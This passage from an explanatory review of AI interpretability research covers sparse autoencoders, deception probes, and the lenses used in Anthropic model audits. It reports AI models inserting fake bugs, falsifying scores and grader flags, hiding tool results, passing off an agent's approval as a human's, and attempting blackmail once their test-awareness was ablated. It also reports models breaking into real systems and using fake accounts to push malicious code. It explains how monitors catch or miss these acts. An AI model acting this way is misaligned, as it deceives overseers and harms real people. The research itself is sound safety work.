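Suppose an SAE has one entry for words that start with S and another for the word "short." If the two directions are perpendicular and each has length 1, representing "short" with both entries adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. If the "short" entry instead points along the sum of the two directions, that entry alone can represent the word, which adds only √2, or about 1.4. Training therefore tends to absorb the first concept into the second entry, and the "starts with S" entry doesn't activate on "short." An entry for deception could have the same kind of gap if a common form of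 fraud had its own entry, and a monitor that checks only the deception entry would miss that fraud.

An entry can also miss its concept because the inputs changed. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the entry didn't respond to the French phrase at all. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in artificial data, where some entries had directions that matched a true feature almost perfectly but were never active when the feature was present. Comparing directions alone would miss this failure, which affected 9% of the apparently recovered features in a well-trained SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

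Dictionaries also change from one training run to the next. Chanin cites evidence that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE with a different random seed. More data helps, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens achieved nearly the same reconstruction quality as the full version, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% closely matched.

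This instability is a practical problem for forecasting, because a forecast such as "entry 4,012 will become active" can be tested only with the same saved dictionary. Someone who trains a new dictionary may not find that entry. The instability may otherwise matter less than it seems, since Ghosh and colleagues cite work showing that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and that different dictionaries cover similar regions of activation space.

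Automatic labels are another source of error, and language models usually both write and score them. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label described the names of researchers and scientific authors.

### Probes for deception

Linear probes have also seemed to detect deception well. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported that probes on Llama 3.3 70B distinguished deceptive from honest answers with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the cutoff set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, a probe flagged 95–99% of the deceptive answers. Smith and colleagues note that Apollo also tried SAE probes, which did worse than the linear ones.

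These numbers are reliable only if the labels used to compute them are accurate. People can usually tell from reading a request whether it asks for something harmful. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model represents as true and whether it intends to mislead someone. A model that writes something false may be mistaken, following an instruction or playing a role, and researchers can't simply look up which. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in late 2025 that the field still lacks the confidently labeled examples needed to evaluate a deception detector.

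The usual workaround is to create examples by telling a model to lie, or by giving it a role in which a character would lie. Apollo trained its probes on data of both kinds. If every deceptive example involves such an instruction and no honest one does, a probe can get perfect scores by detecting the instruction. It can also use topic as a shortcut if the deceptive examples are mostly about crime or money. Apollo's tests included scenarios quite unlike the training data, such as a model hiding insider trading, so its probes are less likely to have relied on the simplest shortcuts. But a probe could still score well across several scenarios by detecting a cue that all of them share. *Position* found false alarms on sarcasm and actors' lines, which suggests that this risk is real.

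Marks thinks interpretability could be most valuable where no dataset separates two explanations of a model's behavior. For example, a model might report what it believes or what its user believes, and it is hard to collect data that show which. Marks and colleagues worked on a smaller version of the problem, a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They removed much of this bias by finding and disabling SAE entries related to gender, without any data that separated gender from profession. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

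Developers have made more progress with probes for misuse, partly because people can label requests by reading them. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In January 2026, Google DeepMind described probes built to detect attempts to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. Existing designs that worked on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Fixing this required new probe designs, and reliable results on other kinds of input also required more varied training data. Pairing a probe with a language model as a second classifier gave the best results for the computation used. These probes are now part of a working product, where they detect misuse in users' requests rather than the model's intentions.

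### Testing the name of a representation

The best way to check a label is to find cases where it and its rivals make different predictions. Suppose a probe separates deceptive from honest answers, and its direction also changes the model's behavior when researchers steer with it. It could still track at least three things, which four test cases would help distinguish:

| Test case | Alarm if it tracks intent to deceive | Alarm if it tracks false statements | Alarm if it tracks role-play |
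|---|---|---|---|
| An actor's false line in a play | No | Yes | Yes |
| An honest mistake | No | Yes | No |
| A true statement chosen to mislead | Yes | No | No |
| A lie with no role or instruction | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone other than the probe's designer should choose the test examples, since a designer tends to think of cases the probe already handles. The probe should also beat a simple baseline that uses only the text, such as a language model given the same conversation. Otherwise, there is little reason to think the probe has detected anything beyond what is in the text. For an entry in an SAE's dictionary, the label should hold for a matching entry in a newly trained dictionary, and no entry in a random dictionary should do equally well.

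Steering experiments need a similar control, such as testing the steered model on other tasks. If subtracting a "deception" direction makes a model lie less but also makes it worse at fiction and arithmetic, the direction probably represents more than deception.

Researchers can build examples for the first two rows of the table fairly easily, by asking the model for a play or picking a question that it gets wrong even when it has no reason to lie. For the last two rows, they have to make a claim about what the model intended, so they face the labeling problem again. It is therefore easier to show that a probe doesn't track deception than to show that it does. A narrower name for what the probe tracks, such as "writes a statement that it calls false when asked separately," is less useful to a safety team, but researchers can check it.

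## What investigations of frontier models have found

When a company audits a model it plans to release, investigators have no planted flaw to compare their findings with, so they have to check what they read in the activations against other evidence, such as the training data or the effect of changing a prompt. Most of the cases below come from Anthropic. In many of them, investigators explained strange behavior that someone had already noticed. In some they detected a problem, and only a few results resemble forecasts.

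### Replies in Russian to English prompts

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, a user in distress wrote in English, mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this conversation with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that describes an activation in words and rebuilds it from the description. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka." When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne," the model still answered in Russian.

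They looked at five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random.

These references often came before any plausible clue in the prompt, so the researchers suspected the fine-tuning data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, a model trained on those pairs could lower its loss by guessing each user's "real" language from faint hints. The team later found training data that matched this description.

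This explanation came after the failure was known, though it included a correct guess about data nobody had yet found. Retraining without the faulty pairs would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem. The internal signal might also be useful as a warning, because it appeared before the first foreign word. But all five conversations ended in a switch, so we can't tell from them how often a foreign language appears in the explanations when the model goes on to answer in English.

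### A tool result that the model ignored

Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes disregarded surprising results from its tools. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which gave the user the misleading impression that the answer came from the tool.

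From the output alone, this could be deliberate deception or something more mundane. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and later used that result. References to deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

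They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and at the answer they outweighed a feature for 92 that came from the tool's result. This is good evidence that the model calculated the answer early. It is weaker evidence for the claim about intent, which rests mainly on where certain words appeared in the explanations.

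### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that the engineer who is going to replace it is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, an NLA explanation contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

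Researchers use the term "unverbalized evaluation awareness" for cases where a model internally represents that it is being tested but doesn't say so. This matters because a model that behaves well when it thinks it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. Researchers can't directly check what the model represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the NLA's readings changed accordingly.

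For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a second model judge whether the explanations referred to a test. One such explanation was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

A rule like this could easily produce false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in a hundred, and the errors were independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

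1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

The method flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.

The team also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analyzed a compound in the lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

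Finally, they steered the model with a vector for being tested, computed from a prompt with a test announcement and a matched prompt without one. Adding the vector raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the share. This is less convincing than the other two checks, since the NLA's input was the same activations the researchers had edited. It shows that an NLA can detect this direction, but not that the direction was active before the edit.

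The method also misses some cases where the model openly says it may be in a test. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's reasoning did. Sampling may explain some of the misses, since the method used only fifty tokens from a response of several thousand, but even the explanations for tokens next to an open mention of the test didn't refer to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing evaluations or conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

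Asking the model afterward whether the conversation was an evaluation may not show whether it recognized this while responding. When asked, the model could combine clues that it hadn't combined earlier, or it could lie.

These readings count as detection. They can give a developer reason not to rely much on a good test result, but they don't show what the model would have done if it had not suspected it was being tested.

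### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the NLA revealed a related problem in a training transcript. The task instructions prohibited macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code, but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. According to the NLA explanations, the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. The model's written output did not mention a grader.

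Anyone who compared the script with its label could have spotted the false claim. The internal reading also pointed to a possible motive, which matters for choosing a fix. More training might correct a careless mistake, but if the model had learned to fool graders, more training with the same grader could make the problem worse.

The reading is plausible, partly because changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation changed Opus 4.6's answers in the number-picking experiment. But that experiment used a toy task and a different model. The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, has about 14 pages on evaluation awareness, including experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of it.

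### The Jacobian lens

An NLA is expensive to train, and its output often includes made-up details. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It gives a ranked list of the words that any given activation tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how a small change to an activation in one layer would change the activations in the final layer. The researchers compute

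J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation in layer ℓ at position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U contains the model's own output weights, which turn a final activation into a score for every token. The norm step rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

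The older logit lens applies the output weights directly to a middle layer, as if every layer arranged information in the same way. Suppose a stream has two entries, and the output weights read "table" from the first and "spider" from the second. A middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), and later layers swap the entries. The logit lens reads (1, 0) as "table." The Jacobian lens first applies the Jacobian for that layer, which is the matrix that swaps the two entries. This turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which the output weights correctly read as "spider."

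Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one text also reflects how the model happens to use the activation in that text. The average keeps what holds across texts. Reading an activation with the precomputed average takes one matrix multiplication per layer plus the usual output step, which is little enough compute to run on many transcripts.

The paper compares these word-linked representations to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a small part of the brain's activity that is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. When the representations were suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes some kind of working memory as unsurprising, because layers pass intermediate results through the residual stream and have to store them there somehow. The review expresses less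 confidence that this memory has every property Anthropic attributes to it.

The lens has several blind spots:

- It names only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two separate words.
- It gives a list without showing how the concepts are related.
- Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and near the end they simply show the next word.
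- Well-practiced computations can bypass these representations, so a habitual form of misbehavior might not show up at all.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented a revision in October called the J++ lens. Some positions in a text contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. The new version sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and combines them with learned weights:

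J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ + …

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The revision also borrows a different method of tracing effects back through the network and filters out spurious words. In the team's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the results as preliminary. The revised version is still one matrix per layer, so an auditor can substitute it for the original, but would need to recalibrate any alarm cutoff chosen for the July version because the same activation can now produce a different list of words.

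### What the lens showed in audits

The July paper applies the lens to four cases from the Opus 4.6 audit.

| What the model did | Words the lens showed | When they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug and decided to insert a fake one | panic, fake | At the comma where it changed course, then at the verb "add" |
| Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic | While it typed the false values and in the sentence where it decided to |
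| Replaced a tool's wrong result without saying so | hiding, secret | As it called the tool, then just after the wrong result |
| Presented another AI agent's approval as a human's | fake, fraud, unsafe | While it wrote the message and as it acted |

In the case of the fake bug, "fake" appeared perhaps a few words before the model wrote anything about deception, and a monitor could have reacted at that point.

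The third case seems to be the same kind of scenario as the rigged arithmetic tool. The NLA referred to deception only at the final answer, whereas the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result had come back. The researchers attribute the early "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. If they are right, a word about concealment can come from the model's instructions as well as its intentions.

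Even the word "fake" is ambiguous, because it appeared both when a model was preparing a deception and when it had detected one. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model requested a search for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented news that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. As the model read the results, the lens showed "fake," "injection" and "fraud," because the model had recognized the results as planted. It then ignored the news and made up research progress instead. An automatic monitor would have to distinguish detecting a deception from preparing one.

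Some internal signals don't lead to matching behavior. Researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it normally disliked. The lens then showed "BUT", which looks like an objection. The model still went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases, so predicting from "BUT" that it was about to change its mind would usually have been wrong.

### Removing the suspicion

The lens also allows a test that comes closer to forecasting. Anthropic's researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 on six versions of a blackmail scenario, 30 times each. It never attempted blackmail, but it wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs. They then ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, such as "fictional," "scenario" and "benchmark." Explicit mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%.

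Zero blackmail attempts in 180 runs would normally suggest, with about 95% confidence, a true rate below 1.7%. That bound applies only to situations that the model also suspects are tests. The ablation supports the forecast that Sonnet 4.5 would sometimes attempt blackmail in a situation like this if it didn't recognize that it was artificial. In most of the altered runs, it still refused for ethical reasons.

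It's hard to know how literally to take the 7%, because removing "fake" and "experiment" may change how the model interprets the emails or weaken its judgment in general, as well as remove its suspicion of a test. Ablating unrelated words of similar strength would help separate these effects. A more realistic version of the scenario would provide another check without editing the model.

The same paper reports an early signal in a model that researchers had deliberately taught to cheat on coding tasks. They trained it first on synthetic documents about ways of cheating, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed words such as "trick" and "secretly" even in the checkpoint before reinforcement learning. It showed almost no such words in an otherwise similar model trained without the documents.

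This is promising as a forecast but easy to overrate, because the documents were about cheating, and narrow training often leaves traces of its subject in the activations whether or not it changes behavior. Estimating the false alarm rate would require models that were trained on documents about cheating but never began to cheat.

The workspace theory also predicted an effect of training. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, teaching it what to say when interrupted should change how it acts without an interruption. The researchers paused Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. Its behavior then improved on tasks without the pause. On a deception benchmark, ablating the directions for 63 ethics-related words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing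 part of the improvement. This is one of the better examples of a theory about internals predicting the effect of training, although the researchers designed the training to produce that effect.

### Incidents on real systems

During several cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into or interfered with real people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of these incidents, which happened in test environments from the same outside company. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

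Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. It identified three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It next searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that this flagged. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Text search was a sensible way to begin, because an activation monitor would have had to process every token of all those transcripts.

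Internals are more useful for determining what the model took its situation to be. If it represented the target as part of a simulation, the faulty setup is mostly to blame, but if it represented the target as real and continued, the model's own disposition is a bigger worry. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The card's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation.

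A representation of "unauthorized access" is hard to interpret during a cybersecurity exercise, because breaking in is the assigned task and the representation might be active even when the model stays within the rules. Comparison with well-behaved runs of the same exercise would help, and one incident makes this possible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. A useful internal signal should distinguish those nine runs from the other 34.

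In one run, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Improved training could be the reason, or the newer models could have recognized that they were being tested.

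An ablation like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help determine whether the newer models take fewer unsanctioned actions because they recognize tests or because they were trained better. If removing their representations of testing brought the actions back, recognition would explain at least part of the improvement. If the actions didn't return, better training would become a more likely explanation, though the ablation might have missed some of the relevant directions.

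Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so in a loose sense it had advance notice of this kind of failure. But knowing about a tendency isn't enough to predict which test will go wrong, and the most useful precaution, checking whether the test environment was connected to the internet, didn't involve interpretability.

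### Which cases become public

Laboratories choose which investigations to publish, and a reading that led investigators to faulty training data usually makes a better case study than a week spent following a misleading explanation. The four lens examples from Opus 4.6 therefore don't show how often "fake" or "fraud" appears when nothing is wrong. The evaluation-awareness study is more informative here because it includes ordinary coding sessions and reports how many it flagged.

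Outsiders can check the methods more easily than the investigations that used them. Anthropic has released code and trained NLAs for open models, as well as J++ lenses and an interactive demonstration. But repeating the Russian-language investigation would require the activations of an unreleased checkpoint and Anthropic's training data. The incident investigations have had somewhat more outside scrutiny. AISI published its own report alongside Anthropic's, and Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

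Laboratories do publish some unflattering findings, as the incident reports show. The problem for forecasting is that nobody publishes a complete list of the warnings interpretability teams raised and which ones came true.

### Less of the reasoning appears in writing

Demand for internal monitoring is growing because monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, is becoming less effective. Developers often look for misbehavior there, but this works only when the model writes out the important reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

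Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. This is a problem for behavioral tests, because when a model often suspects it is being tested, testers have fewer runs without that suspicion to compare against.

Reading activations doesn't automatically solve either problem. A model that needs fewer written steps might do more of its reasoning in representations that the lens can read, or it might turn that reasoning into a practiced routine that bypasses them. Monitors also need calibration, and while the chain of thought still reveals most misbehavior, researchers can use it to label examples and check internal detectors against them. That becomes harder as the written reasoning becomes less informative, which is a good reason to collect those examples now.

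### How research teams have changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely toward problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The change followed the team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team planned to choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and to judge its progress by experiment.

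Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Its main goal had been to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. Lindsey says the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. The team still wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, and it continues to do basic research on how models think and generalize.

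Both teams got results with only a partial understanding of their models. Investigators traced Opus 4.6's Russian replies to bad data, for example, without a full account of how the model works. But each of those investigations started from a particular transcript or suspicion. Partial tools are much less suited to showing that no input would trigger dangerous behavior in a model.

That is one reason some researchers still want a more complete account. The Alignment Research Center is trying to calculate the probability of rare failures from a network's structure. Cammarata's claim that most neurons already have understandable roles has also renewed hopes of interpreting whole networks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, where Cammarata works. Altman, OpenAI's chief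 executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

The evidence for readable neurons, however, comes from open models. testingthewaters expects at least some of it to carry over to the laboratories' own models, but notes that outsiders can't check this because the architectures are secret. A laboratory could show whether the techniques work by running Goodfire's tests on one of its own models and publishing the share of neurons left unexplained and the kinds of text used.
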